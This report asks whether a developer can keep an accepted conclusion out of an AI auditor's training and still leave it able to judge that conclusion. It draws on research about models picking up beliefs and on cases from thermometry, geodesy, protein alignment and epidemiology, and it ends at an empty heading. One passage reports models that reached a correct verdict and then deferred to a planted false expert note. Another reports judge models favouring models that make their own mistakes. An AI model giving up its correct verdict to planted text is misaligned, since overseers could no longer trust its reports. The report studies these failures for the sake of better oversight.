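# Can a conclusion be withheld from an auditor without losing the ability to judge it?

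## Why withhold a conclusion, and the argument that it cannot be done cheaply

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of numbers inside the program until it accurately predicts each next word in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the public internet. These systems answer questions, write software and increasingly check work, including the work of other AI systems. They could also check what people believe. A profession may accept a mistaken view for decades, and an AI system with a broad command of the evidence might catch the mistake. In this report, the *audited conclusion*, or C, is the accepted view being checked, and the *auditor* is the AI system that judges it.

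A developer who wants an independent verdict on C may try *withholding*, which means keeping C out of everything the auditor learns from, by any method, so that the auditor does not inherit the mistake it should find. But the people who accept C also wrote the textbooks, collected the data and developed the techniques that anyone needs to judge C. Some of that material states C outright, some assumes it, and some uses it to teach other things. If the developer removes all of it, the auditor may be fully independent but unable to judge C.

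### How a model picks up a view

Pretraining is the main phase of a language model's training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes it as learning the distribution of language from a corpus (a body of text) that inevitably contains errors and half-truths. Pretraining favours only good prediction. If ten thousand documents assert a falsehood and a dozen deny it, a model predicts the corpus better by giving the falsehood a high probability. Here, saying that a model "holds" a view means only that it assigns high probability to text asserting the view and answers accordingly. Later stages of training shift this somewhat by rewarding some answers over others, though people choose those rewards too.

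*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed the model OLMo through its training and found that how often a fact appeared in the text strongly predicted whether the model could recall it. This relationship appeared early and grew stronger. Many people repeat an accepted conclusion, so C is about the easiest thing for a model to learn.

Models seem to learn methods somewhat differently from facts. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced two models' answers to factual and mathematical questions. For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, it almost never did, and the influential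 documents often demonstrated a procedure, such as finding a slope by formula or in code. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to remove a fact and keep a skill. But the mathematics was simple, and teaching a model to infer causes from medical records may well require a contested result, which teaching it to find slopes does not.

A model can also pick up a view that hardly any of its training documents state. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus, all written from a single belief about the self, such as that one is incapable. Words naming the belief occurred in at most 1.2% of the replies. After training, the models chose that belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often on kinds of question that the training had not covered,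 such as how to explain an event or cope with it. Beliefs about the self are not scientific conclusions, so the result applies here only by analogy, but it suggests that a word search for C would be a poor way to find everything that conveys C.

### Why the auditor tends to share the mistake

Medicine offers an example of an inherited error. Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, tested four commercial models on misconceptions about race, some of which earlier research had found among medical trainees, and found that the models repeated such misconceptions. But models do not simply copy popular opinion. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports that people believe these myths more than models do. Popular psychology is probably an easy case, because psychologists have published plenty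 of debunking that a model can learn from. There is much less of it to learn from when the experts themselves hold C.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark 39 models' answers to exam-style questions, relying only on what the judges already knew. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. After the researchers controlled for the marked models' accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, but it remained for every judge. Across 130 models, mistakes also grew more alike as capability rose, so these results give no reason to expect more capable auditors to be more independent.

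Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer as another model then marks that answer as right. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training text, similar later training and similar architecture as causes.

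The three experiments measured correlations between models, but not an auditor's correlation with the profession it audits. Inferring the second from the first seems fairly safe if common text explains much of the agreement between models, since people wrote it.

A little probability theory gives the cost of shared error. Let F be the fact that the field accepts C, and A the fact that the auditor endorses C. The evidence that F and A together provide for C is the ratio

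$$\frac{P(F, A \mid C)}{P(F, A \mid \text{not } C)} = \frac{P(F \mid C)}{P(F \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(A \mid F, C)}{P(A \mid F, \text{not } C)}$$

The last fraction is the auditor's contribution. Suppose an auditor has absorbed C from the field, and endorses it 95% of the time if C is true and 90% of the time if C is false. The fraction is then about 1.06, so the endorsement tells us next to nothing, and the auditor misses nine mistakes out of ten. An auditor that endorses C 80% of the time when it is true and 20% when it is false contributes a factor of 4 and catches eight mistakes out of ten. (The percentages are made up.)

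Philosophers disagree about how far this generalises. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, holds that opinions which depend on one another can sometimes carry extra weight, and that the formal argument that they never do rests on an illegitimate assumption. The case for withholding needs only the empirical claim that an auditor taught C by the field will often have a fraction close to 1, so it does not depend on the general principle Coady rejects.

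A simpler remedy would be to let the auditor know C and trust it to follow the evidence. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Grounded but Not Immune*. They gave models the tools to check whether another AI system had completed a task, then added a false note saying that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a model had got right without it. In 67 to 75% of these reversals in two Claude models, the model investigated, stated the correct conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the expert. The effect could be weaker or stronger for C, which the auditor would have learned rather than read in its instructions, but access to good evidence is evidently not enough to ensure that a model follows it.

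### The two demands

The auditor has to meet two demands. The first is *ignorance of C*, which means not having learned C from the people who accept it, or learned that they accept it. The second is *competence to judge C*, which means being able to find, understand and weigh the evidence that bears on C. Failing to meet either demand ruins the audit in the same way. An auditor that knows nothing and tosses a coin endorses C half the time whether C is true or false, so its fraction, the ratio of those two endorsement rates, is exactly 1.

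An auditor who hasn't been told C is still allowed to arrive at it. If C is true, a good auditor should reach it from the data and methods, which is *re-derivation*. *Leakage* spoils the audit, because the auditor then gets C from signs that other people believe it.

An auditor of the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, must not know the accepted answer but must still know epidemiology, including how to follow two groups of people over the years, how to tell a cause from a coincidence, and how far to trust a death certificate. Many epidemiology courses teach these skills using smoking as an example.

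*Entanglement* is the degree to which removing C unavoidably removes or damages what the auditor needs to judge it. Goel and colleagues faced the same difficulty in a different setting. To show that similarity between models causes the bias they measured, they would have needed a way to make a model less similar to others without harming its capabilities, which they call "a challenging open problem".

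### The argument that loss is unavoidable

The pessimistic case has four premises.

1. Judging C takes particular data and methods.
2. People produced those data, or taught or calibrated those methods, by relying on C. (To calibrate a method is to check or adjust it against results that one takes as known.)
3. Whatever relies on C has to go along with C, because otherwise the auditor can read C off it.
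4. Nothing else supplies what then goes missing.

If all four hold, an auditor kept ignorant of C judges C less well than it otherwise could, however carefully C is removed. The loss is larger when more of the needed material relies on C and there is less to replace it.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, although a conclusion supported by several separate lines of evidence doesn't depend on any one of them. Premise 2 is a historical claim that holds for only some conclusions. Most of the dispute is about what has to be removed and whether anything can replace it.

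There is decent experimental evidence that models can recover a withheld conclusion from the surrounding text. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that models can infer a censored fact from hints scattered over many training documents. In one task, a model inferred that an unnamed city was Paris, but the ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued training an English model on Persian text from which they had cut 500 facts. When they removed only sentences containing both halves of a fact (such as Einstein and Princeton, for the place where Einstein died), the model still answered 40.0% of the questions correctly in Persian, against 46.6% with nothing removed. Removing every sentence that mentioned the subject lowered this to 32.4%. The researchers suspect that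 the model had been joining the two halves across neighbouring sentences.

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes testing whether models can make discoveries by removing a known result and seeing whether the model can find it again. Yang argues that a fair test must remove the result's whole *forget-closure*, meaning its paraphrases, the lesser results that lead to it and any chain of reasoning from which a model could rebuild it. That is right for Yang's purpose, but an audit should remove less, because some of what leads to C is the evidence for C. For example, the auditor should see lung cancer rates among smokers and non-smokers, even though a competent reader could infer the conclusion from them, but should not see a remark that "everyone now knows about tobacco", which also lets the reader infer it. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for traces of belief but self-defeating for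 evidence, and its strength depends on how much of the material is both.

Premise 4 looks too strong in at least one small case. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) tested models on an odd English construction, as in "a beautiful five days". Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the tests. Models trained without any detected instance of the construction still passed 47%, where chance was about 6%. Performance worsened when the researchers also removed related constructions such as "a few days is", and removing a similar amount of other text did much less harm. The related constructions had therefore partly made up for the missing one. Grammar is unusually regular, and an empirical science may have less related material from which a withheld conclusion could be inferred.

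Replacement of this kind is awkward for an auditor because whatever restores the skill may also restore C. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) divides the facts specific to one encyclopedia article into *unique* facts, which a model retrained without the article gets wrong, and *inferred* facts, which the retrained model still gets right. A developer who withholds C wants the field's verdict to behave like a unique fact and the field's know-how like an inferred one.

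### Measuring the loss

*Competence loss* is how much withholding C reduces the auditor's ability to judge questions of the same kind. It has to be measured on similar questions with known answers. The auditor's answer about C itself can't be graded because the truth of C is in doubt, and an auditor that rejects C may have lost competence or may have found the error. For the smoking auditor, the test questions might be about whether some other exposure causes some other disease, in cases that independent evidence has since settled.

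The developer then trains three auditors that differ only in their text:

- The *full* auditor gets everything.
- The *withheld* auditor gets everything except C and its *dependents*, which are the statements, data and methods that people derived from C or that assume it.
- The *control* auditor loses an equal amount of text picked at random, with C and its dependents left in.

Competence loss is the control auditor's score minus the withheld auditor's score. The control is needed because any model may get worse with less text to learn from, for reasons unrelated to C. The difference between the full and control auditors' scores measures this effect.

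Oji and colleagues ran the same three-way comparison on their 500 facts. The full model scored 46.6%. The model without any mention of the subjects, which had lost 8.5% of its Persian text, scored 32.4%. A control that had lost 7.8% at random, but kept every sentence about the facts, scored 47.2%. Removing text at random therefore did not measurably lower the score, and the whole 14.8-point difference between the two reduced models came from what the removed sentences contained.

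That comparison shows how to do the arithmetic, but the researchers asked about the same facts they had removed. In an audit, those 14.8 points would measure how ignorant the auditor had been made, rather than any loss of competence. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which removes biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, has a more suitable design. It tests the model separately on biology, on related subjects such as medicine and chemistry, and on general ones such as history. An auditor's loss of competence would appear mainly in the related subjects.

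The choice of test questions can make the loss of ability look larger or smaller than it is. If an answer depends on C, an auditor denied C will fail the question by design, and the developer will mistake its missing knowledge for a lack of ability. Easy questions hide a real loss. Oji and colleagues' 32.4% came from questions whose wrong options were near misses. The same model scored 42.4% when the wrong options were random, because loose association was often enough to pick the right one. Chance differences between training runs also affect results, so Misra and Mahowald averaged three runs for each result.

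The measure also assumes that skill on the neighbouring questions predicts skill on C. This assumption is weakest when C is the central result of its field, because few neighbouring questions may then have answers that do not depend on C.

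## Data that were produced by assuming the conclusion

Premise 2 of the pessimistic argument is that people relied on C to produce the data an auditor needs. Every test relies on assumptions. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a single hypothesis has no observable consequences until we combine it with other beliefs, called *auxiliary assumptions*. *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* notes that these include beliefs about how the measuring instruments work. For example, a doctor who tests whether a drug lowers blood pressure has to assume that the inflatable cuff measures blood pressure. If the readings do not fall, the doctor cannot tell by logic alone whether the drug or the cuff is at fault.

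None of this harms an auditor if the auxiliary assumptions are unrelated to C. A developer can withhold the claim that the drug works without changing the cuff readings. The harm comes when C is one of the assumptions used to produce the data. Even then, C usually affects only some of the numbers, and it matters a lot which ones.

### Thermometers that assume even expansion

Suppose C is the claim that mercury expands by the same volume with each degree of temperature. Early thermometer makers marked where the mercury stood in melting ice and in boiling water, called the two levels 0 and 100, and divided the space between them into equal parts, which assumes C. A researcher who measures the expansion of mercury with such a thermometer will find that it is even, whether or not C is true.

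Switching to another liquid does not help. When a mercury thermometer reads 50°C, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one 26, although all three agree at 0 and 100, where their makers calibrated them. At most one of these liquids can expand evenly. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, calls this difficulty the *problem of nomic measurement* (nomic means law-like). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Chang's book of the same name, breaks it into steps. We want to know a quantity X (temperature), but we can observe only another quantity Y (the height of a liquid). To infer X from Y, we need a law connecting them, but to test that law we would already need to know X.

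In 1772 the Swiss natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to calculate the true temperature by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions. Equal amounts at 0 and 100, for example, should mix to 50. In his trials, the mercury thermometer came closest to the calculated temperatures. Where the calculation gave 40, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. But the calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming. The chemist John Dalton thought this was false, and objected in 1808 that mixing was of little use until someone had settled the point. De Luc had replaced an assumption about mercury with one about water, which nobody could check without a thermometer either.

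The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made more progress with a weaker requirement, *comparability*, in results published in 1847: if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, then all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another in the same circumstances. Mercury thermometers did not meet this requirement. When an air thermometer, which works by the pressure or volume of trapped air, read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of one kind of crystal glass read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354.0°C. Two air thermometers that Regnault had filled to different densities stayed within 0.3°C of each other up to about 340°C.

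The comparison relies only on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real property has no more than one value in a given situation, so it needs no theory of heat. But Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out that Regnault had shown the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, and had not proved it correct. If all air thermometers erred in the same way, they would still agree, just as language models often agree on the same wrong answer. The failure of the mercury thermometers also doesn't show that mercury expands unevenly, because glass expands too and Regnault had varied the glass. This is Duhem's problem again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, a failed prediction typically leaves people free to give up a background belief instead of the hypothesis they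 set out to test.

In this case, C contaminates only the column of degrees. The heights of the liquids and the pressures of the gases do not depend on C, and they are enough for much of Regnault's comparison. In the hottest of the trials with two densities of air, the pressure rose to 2.225 times its ice-point value in one instrument and 2.224 times in the other, and anyone can calculate those ratios without a temperature scale. An auditor could therefore work from the heights, the pressures and a note of which instruments sat in the same bath.

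Even after discrediting mercury thermometers, Regnault used them in his own apparatus to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. Chang thinks this was legitimate, partly because the tubes held so little air that an error there would barely have changed the result, and partly because mercury and air thermometers agree well at moderate temperatures. That seems right, and if so, a developer need not discard a measurement merely because C played a small part in it.

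### Satellite positions and plate motion

The plates that make up the Earth's outer shell move a few centimetres a year. Suppose C is an accepted model of how they move. The obvious data for judging it are the positions and velocities of ground stations. Geodesists, who measure the shape of the Earth, obtain these using satellites, lasers and radio telescopes, and express them in a shared coordinate system called the International Terrestrial Reference Frame (ITRF).

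According to *Terrestrial reference systems and frames* (2019) by the IERS, the international service responsible for the frame, no measuring technique can detect how the frame as a whole should be oriented or how that orientation changes over time, so its compilers have to set both by convention. The observations show how stations move relative to one another, but not whether the whole network is also turning.

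For versions ITRF88 to ITRF90, the compilers estimated no global velocities and recommended velocities from a published plate model. Comparing those velocities with the model would have compared it with itself. From ITRF91 onwards, they estimated velocities from observations, and in most versions they used a plate model only to set the overall rotation. For ITRF2000, they took that rotation from the geological model NNR-NUVEL-1A.

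Later versions kept this choice. ITRF2005 took its rotation from ITRF2000, ITRF2008 from ITRF2005, and ITRF2014 from ITRF2008. Altamimi, Rebischung and colleagues (2023), in *ITRF2020*, set the rotation of the new frame to match ITRF2014. Altamimi, Rebischung and colleagues (2026) report updates released in December 2024 and September 2025, and Altamimi (2026) reports no net rotation between ITRF2020 and these updates. The rule for orienting ITRF2020 names only ITRF2014, so a developer who searched it for the name of the plate model would not find the assumption.

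It is easy to calculate how much damage this does. Let station *i* have position $r_i$ and velocity $v_i$. Changing the rotation of the frame adds $\omega \times r_i$ to every velocity, where $\omega$ consists of just three numbers, one for each axis. The squared distance between two stations changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}|r_i - r_j|^2 = 2\,(r_i - r_j)\cdot(v_i - v_j)$$

and the change of frame adds

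$$2\,(r_i - r_j)\cdot\big(\omega \times (r_i - r_j)\big) = 0$$

because a cross product is perpendicular to both of the vectors in it. Distances between stations therefore come out the same whichever plate model the compilers used for the alignment. (They do depend on the scale of the frame, but that comes from physical quantities such as the speed of light, and from no plate model.)

Geodesists have relied on this for decades. In *Long Baseline Vector Determinations and Intercomparisons*, Knight reports measurements between American radio telescopes. An error of a thousandth of a second in the Earth's rotation was enough to shift some components of the line between two of them by 30 centimetres. Knight avoided the problem by using the line's length, which is "independent of rotations", and found that it had changed by no more than a few centimetres a year. In *Geodesy by radio interferometry*,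 Herring, Shapiro and colleagues (1986) later estimated distances between telescopes in North America and Europe from 211 observing sessions, as evidence that the plates are moving now. According to Geoscience Australia's *Very Long Baseline Interferometry* (2017), this technique provided the first direct confirmation of plate motion, at the end of the 1980s.

These distances could have disagreed with the plate models, and in one respect they did. Heki, Takahashi and Kondo (1989) found in *The baseline length changes of circumpacific VLBI networks* that the measured rates agreed well overall with the predicted ones, but that the deviations correlated negatively with baseline length, far more strongly than chance would explain.

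Geodesists have even used velocities expressed in the contaminated frame to correct the model that contaminated it. The frame should have no net rotation relative to the Earth's surface, so the rotations of all the patches of surface should add up to zero. Kreemer, Lavallée and colleagues (2006), in *On the stability of a geodetic no-net-rotation frame*, calculated this sum from more than 5,700 measured velocities expressed in ITRF2000 and found that ITRF2000 was off by up to 3.1 millimetres a year. Their correction changes every plate's rotation by the same amount, so the differences between plates stay the same. About the Earth's polar axis, for example, the Pacific plate goes from −0.608 to −0.589 degrees per million years and the North American plate from −0.017 to 0.002, while the difference between them remains 0.591.

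So for most questions about plate motion, the contamination amounts to three numbers, and working with distances or with differences between plates removes them. But we cannot use the frame's velocities to answer questions about those three numbers, such as whether the whole surface is slowly turning relative to the deep interior, because the compilers set the answer by convention.

### Protein comparison with and without an evolutionary model

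A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters from an alphabet of 20. To test whether two proteins are related, a program lines up their strings and scores the match using a *substitution matrix*, a table with a score for every pair of letters. The score is high for pairs that often appear opposite each other in related proteins and low for pairs that rarely do.

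For years the standard tables were the PAM (percent accepted mutation) matrices of the biochemist Margaret Dayhoff. Mount's *Using BLOSUM in Sequence Alignments* explains that they came from a small number of sequences and an evolutionary model of how proteins change. Dayhoff observed changes between close relatives, with sequences at least 85% identical, and extrapolated to distant ones. This step assumes that distant relatives diverged by the same process as close ones, only for longer. Suppose that assumption is C. A PAM score for distant relatives then depends on C, and so does any alignment a program makes with that score, because the score affects which letters the program pairs. A biologist who tests C by counting the substitutions in such alignments is counting pairs that were selected partly by assuming C.

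Henikoff and Henikoff (1992), in *Amino acid substitution matrices from protein blocks*, rebuilt the tool without the extrapolation. They started from about 2,000 *blocks*, which are stretches where the members of a protein family line up without gaps, and simply counted pairs of letters in each column. Their own example is a column of ten sequences, nine with the letter A and one with S. Ten letters make 45 pairs, of which 36 are A with A and 9 are A with S, so the observed frequencies are 0.8 and 0.2. Since nine letters in ten are A, chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for A with A and 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 for A with S. The score of a pair is

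$$s = \log_2\frac{\text{observed frequency}}{\text{expected frequency}}$$

which comes to about −0.02 for A with A and 0.15 for A with S. Over all the blocks, the same counting gives the BLOSUM matrices. No ancestor, mutation rate or length of time enters the calculation.

The BLOSUM matrices also performed better than the PAM matrices. On three proteins whose correct alignment was known from their three-dimensional structures, the same program misplaced 30 or 31 positions with PAM and 6 to 9 with BLOSUM. In searches for the members of 504 protein groups, BLOSUM 62 did better than the best PAM matrix in 90 groups and worse in 23. Removing an assumption therefore does not have to reduce competence, and here it coincided with an improvement.

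It is less clear that removing the assumption caused the gain. The Henikoffs had much more data than Dayhoff, but this probably doesn't explain the gain, since two updates of Dayhoff's tables with more data did no better than the original. They also counted only in the most conserved regions of proteins, where evolution may work under different constraints, which they suggest could explain many of the differences. The search results also call for some caution, because the groups used for grading largely overlapped with those that supplied the blocks. The structural comparison does not have this problem, but it covers only three proteins.

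BLOSUM still takes two things from earlier work. The Henikoffs' program needed a substitution matrix to construct blocks, but a substitution matrix was what they were trying to produce. They began with a neutral table that scores 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, built blocks with it, calculated a matrix from the blocks, and used that matrix to build new blocks. After another round, the matrices had almost stopped changing. Starting from a PAM matrix gave approximately the same result, so the starting assumption had little effect.

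The Henikoffs also took their list of protein families from a catalogue called Prosite, and repeating their procedure does not test whether Prosite grouped the proteins correctly. BLOSUM would therefore help an auditor check Dayhoff's extrapolation, but it would be much less useful for checking the claim that the proteins in those families are really related.

### When the conclusion decides which instruments count as good

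C can also do damage without entering any calculation, by affecting which results people believe. The sociologist Harry Collins calls one version of this the *experimenters' regress*. Franklin (1999) summarises it in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*: a correct outcome is one that a good apparatus gives, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome. When people dispute the outcome, they have no independent way to tell whose apparatus is good.

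Collins's best-known case concerns Joseph Weber, an American physicist who reported around 1970 that a pair of detectors had picked up gravitational waves, the ripples in space predicted by Einstein's general relativity. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Either Weber was wrong or the other detectors were not good enough, and it seems that physicists could tell which only by knowing whether waves of that strength were arriving. They nevertheless reached a consensus against Weber by 1975, according to Nautilus. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) describes Collins's view that calibration alone could not have settled the matter, and that an agreement from outside the experimental procedures broke the circle.

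Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of physics, replies that calibration is a reasonable way to validate an instrument independently of how anyone interprets its results. Physicists could give a detector an electrical push of known size and see whether it registered, without taking a view on whether gravitational waves were arriving. Collins answers that they must still accept the push as a fair substitute for a wave. In notes published by Cardiff University, he observes that Weber could have held out longer by rejecting this calibration, and that a theory Weber proposed in 1984 seems to rule out some other substitutes as well.

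Collins is right that the physicists had to make a judgement, but they were judging whether a detector responds to electrical and gravitational forces alike. That assumption is different from C, so their reasoning is not circular. Another objection to Weber did not need a substitute. Weber counted signals that appeared in two detectors at the same moment, and he reported such coincidences between recordings that turned out to have been made four hours apart. No passing wave could have caused those. Something in Weber's analysis was evidently producing coincidences out of noise, whether or not waves were arriving.

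For an auditor of Weber's claim, everyone's opinions about which detectors were good are contaminated, because they may simply restate the consensus. The auditor can still use the detectors' responses to electrical pushes and the times of the recordings.

### Glymour's bootstrap condition

The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) that researchers may use a hypothesis to interpret the data that test it. Simplified somewhat, his *bootstrap condition* requires that researchers can use the data, and the hypothesis where needed, to calculate values that agree with the hypothesis. It also requires that the same calculation would have given values that contradict the hypothesis for some other data they could have obtained.

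Suppose C is the claim that a spring stretches in proportion to its load. One weight stretches the spring by 2 cm, so assuming C, its stiffness is 1/2 = 0.5 weights per centimetre. Three of the same weights stretch it by 6 cm, which again gives 3/6 = 0.5. Both calculations assume C, but together they test it, because a stretch of 7 cm would have given 3/7, or about 0.43, and a spring that obeys C cannot have two stiffnesses. If the researchers had hung only one weight, any stretch would have given some stiffness and nothing could have contradicted C. Measuring the expansion of mercury with a mercury thermometer fails to test its assumption for the same reason. Regnault's comparison does test its assumption, because it calculates the same temperature twice and the two answers can differ.

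The condition requires only that contrary data were possible, whereas an auditor also needs to know how likely they were. Say that the researchers count anything from 5.8 to 6.2 cm as agreement. If C is true, they get agreement 95% of the time, and measurement errors push the other 5% of readings outside the range. If C is false, let the stretch be equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 8 cm, which makes the chance of agreement 0.4/4, or 10%. Agreement then favours C by a factor of 9.5. (These numbers are invented, and the factor is the same kind of ratio as the one for an auditor's endorsement.)

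Suppose the researchers are so sure of C that they blame every reading outside the range on a bad spring and try new springs until one agrees. They will report agreement whether C is true or false, so the factor drops to 1. This is a small example of the experimenters' regress. The damage can be undone if they kept the rejected readings, because about one reading in twenty would be rejected if C were true and nine in ten if it were false. A developer preparing data for an auditor should therefore make an effort to find the data that earlier researchers rejected.

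### When contaminated data remain usable

Dethier (2018), in *On the Role of Auxiliary Assumptions in the Production of Evidence*, argues that Duhem conflated the assumptions needed to derive a prediction with those needed for the result to count as evidence. An auditor should care mainly about the second kind. This suggests that data produced by assuming a conclusion can still be used to judge it if the same procedure would have been clearly less likely to produce them had the conclusion been false.

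Applying it requires knowing something about where C entered. If C entered through a calculation that the developer can undo or avoid, the auditor can have the liquid heights or the station distances instead of the processed numbers. The auditor then can't read C off the processed numbers either, which weakens premise 3 as well as premise 2. If people used C to decide which observations to keep, and the rest are gone, recalculation can't recover them. The most common case is probably in between, where nobody can remove the effect of C but somebody can work out how large it could be at most.

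Suppose an auditor of the claim that smoking causes lung cancer has to rely on death certificates. Doctors who already believe the claim may look harder for lung cancer in smokers. If they recognise 90% of the cases among smokers and only 60% among non-smokers, the certificates will show a rate 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as high in smokers even if the true rates are equal. A recorded difference of 1.5 times would therefore be worthless as evidence, but a tenfold difference would still be useful, because doctors would have to miss 91% of the cases among non-smokers to produce it from equal true rates. Post-mortems by pathologists who did not know who had smoked could check whether doctors had missed that many.

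Explaining this bias to the auditor would reveal what the doctors believed, which is leakage. But the auditor can still correct for the bias if the developer tells it only that the certificates may have caught different shares of the cases in the two groups, and how far apart those shares could be.

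## Methods taught through accepted results

An auditor with reliable death certificates still has to know how to infer causes from them, and people learn that mostly from earlier studies. *When “facts” are not facts* calls Doll and Hill's (1950) work on smoking and lung cancer the "prime example" of causal inference in epidemiology. A developer who withholds the claim that smoking causes lung cancer has to withhold that example too, and the auditor may then never learn the methods that epidemiologists teach with it.

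That is premise 2 of the pessimistic argument, applied to methods. How much the auditor loses depends on whether premise 4 is true, that is, whether nothing else can replace the example.

### Learning from solved problems

The best-known reason to expect a loss comes from the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists learn laws and theories by working through applications, never in the abstract. In a 1969 postscript, he named these solved problems *exemplars*. They include the problems students meet in laboratories, exams and the ends of textbook chapters, and some that researchers later meet in journals.

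Kuhn's main example is Newton's second law, *f = ma*, which physicists seldom use in that form. For a falling object and for a simple pendulum it becomes, respectively,

$$mg = m\frac{d^2s}{dt^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad mg\sin\theta = -ml\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}$$

and for a gyroscope it is harder still to recognise. The bare law does not tell a student which forces to count. Students regularly report that they understood a chapter perfectly and then could not solve the problems at the end of it. According to Kuhn, they usually get unstuck by seeing that a new problem is like one they have already solved.

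Researchers do the same. Galileo came to see a ball rolling down one slope and up another as a kind of pendulum. Christiaan Huygens solved the problem of a solid pendulum by imagining it as made up of many small pendulums like Galileo's, and Daniel Bernoulli then worked out how fast water leaves a tank by treating the water like Huygens's pendulum. All three problems use one law, "Actual descent equals potential ascent". Kuhn points out that these words mean almost nothing to a reader who doesn't know the problems. If he is right, an auditor given the rules of epidemiology but none of its solved problems may be unable to apply the rules.

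This argument shows that a student needs some exemplars, but the pessimist must show that a student needs a particular one. Kuhn does not claim this, and writes that a theory enters the textbooks with "those same applications or others". Kindi, in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, contrasts scientific exemplars with the model verbs in a grammar book. A language student can learn to conjugate from a different verb, or straight from the rule, so the book's verb is dispensable. Scientific exemplars are different because scientists extend them to new problems rather than just copying them. But some methods in epidemiology are much closer to conjugation than others, and the developer can check them one at a time.

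Replacing an exemplar may still change how the auditor judges. Kuhn describes an investigator who asked a chemist and a physicist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because it behaves like one in the theory of gases, and the physicist said no, because it has no molecular spectrum. Both were competent, but they had trained on different problems. An auditor that learned epidemiology by studying cholera might disagree with people who learned it by studying tobacco, and a developer should not automatically count that disagreement as a loss.

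Kuhn also observed that scientists start looking for explicit rules when they stop trusting their accepted solutions. Something similar happened in epidemiology. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* dates the field's first discussions of causality to the tobacco controversy of the late 1950s and early 1960s. Epidemiologists therefore wrote down much of their method while C was still in dispute, which makes it easier to separate the method from C now.

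### Case-control studies and relative risk

A *case-control study* compares the past exposures of people who have a disease (the cases) with those of similar people who do not (the controls). Doll and Hill describe an early German report from 1939, in which only 3 of 86 men with lung cancer were non-smokers. That number means little until we know how many men without lung cancer smoked, which is why a case-control study needs controls.

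Suppose that 90 of 100 cases and 50 of 100 controls were exposed to something. The odds of exposure are 90/10 = 9 among the cases and 50/50 = 1 among the controls, so the *odds ratio* is 9. Researchers usually want the *relative risk*, the risk of disease among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. A case-control study cannot give this directly, because the researchers decided how many sick people to include. But the American statistician Jerome Cornfield showed that the odds ratio is close to the relative risk if the disease is rare. If 1% of exposed people and 0.1% of unexposed people fall ill, the relative risk is 10 and the odds ratio is 10.1. If 50% and 25% fall ill, the relative risk is 2 but the odds ratio is 3.

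This reasoning doesn't depend on smoking, although the original mentions it. Cornfield, in *A Statistical Problem Arising from Retrospective Studies*, introduces the problem with the risks of "say, lung cancer" among "say, smokers and nonsmokers". The word "say" suggests that another disease would do just as well. Schield's bibliography lists a 1951 paper that had already applied the method to cancers of the breast and cervix as well as the lung.

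Choosing controls is harder to learn, and a good example matters more. Hill, in *The Environment and Disease* (1965), borrows one that has nothing to do with tobacco. Researchers ask patients in hospital for an ulcer operation about recent crises at home, and ask hernia patients the same questions for comparison. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he can put off a hernia operation. The hernia patients will therefore report too few crises, and ulcers will seem to follow from domestic trouble even if they don't. Hill adds that repeating the study the same way, however many times, would not remove the error.

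An auditor can learn relative risk from the London doctor John Snow's study of the 1854 cholera epidemic. In the opening weeks, 71 people died per 10,000 houses supplied by a company that sold polluted water, against 5 per 10,000 supplied by one with cleaner water, a ratio of about 14. Hill notes that the death rate was low even among the polluted company's customers, so the case also shows why a ratio can be informative when the absolute numbers are small. An auditor that learned these two methods without using smoking as an example would lose very little.

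### Cornfield's argument about confounding

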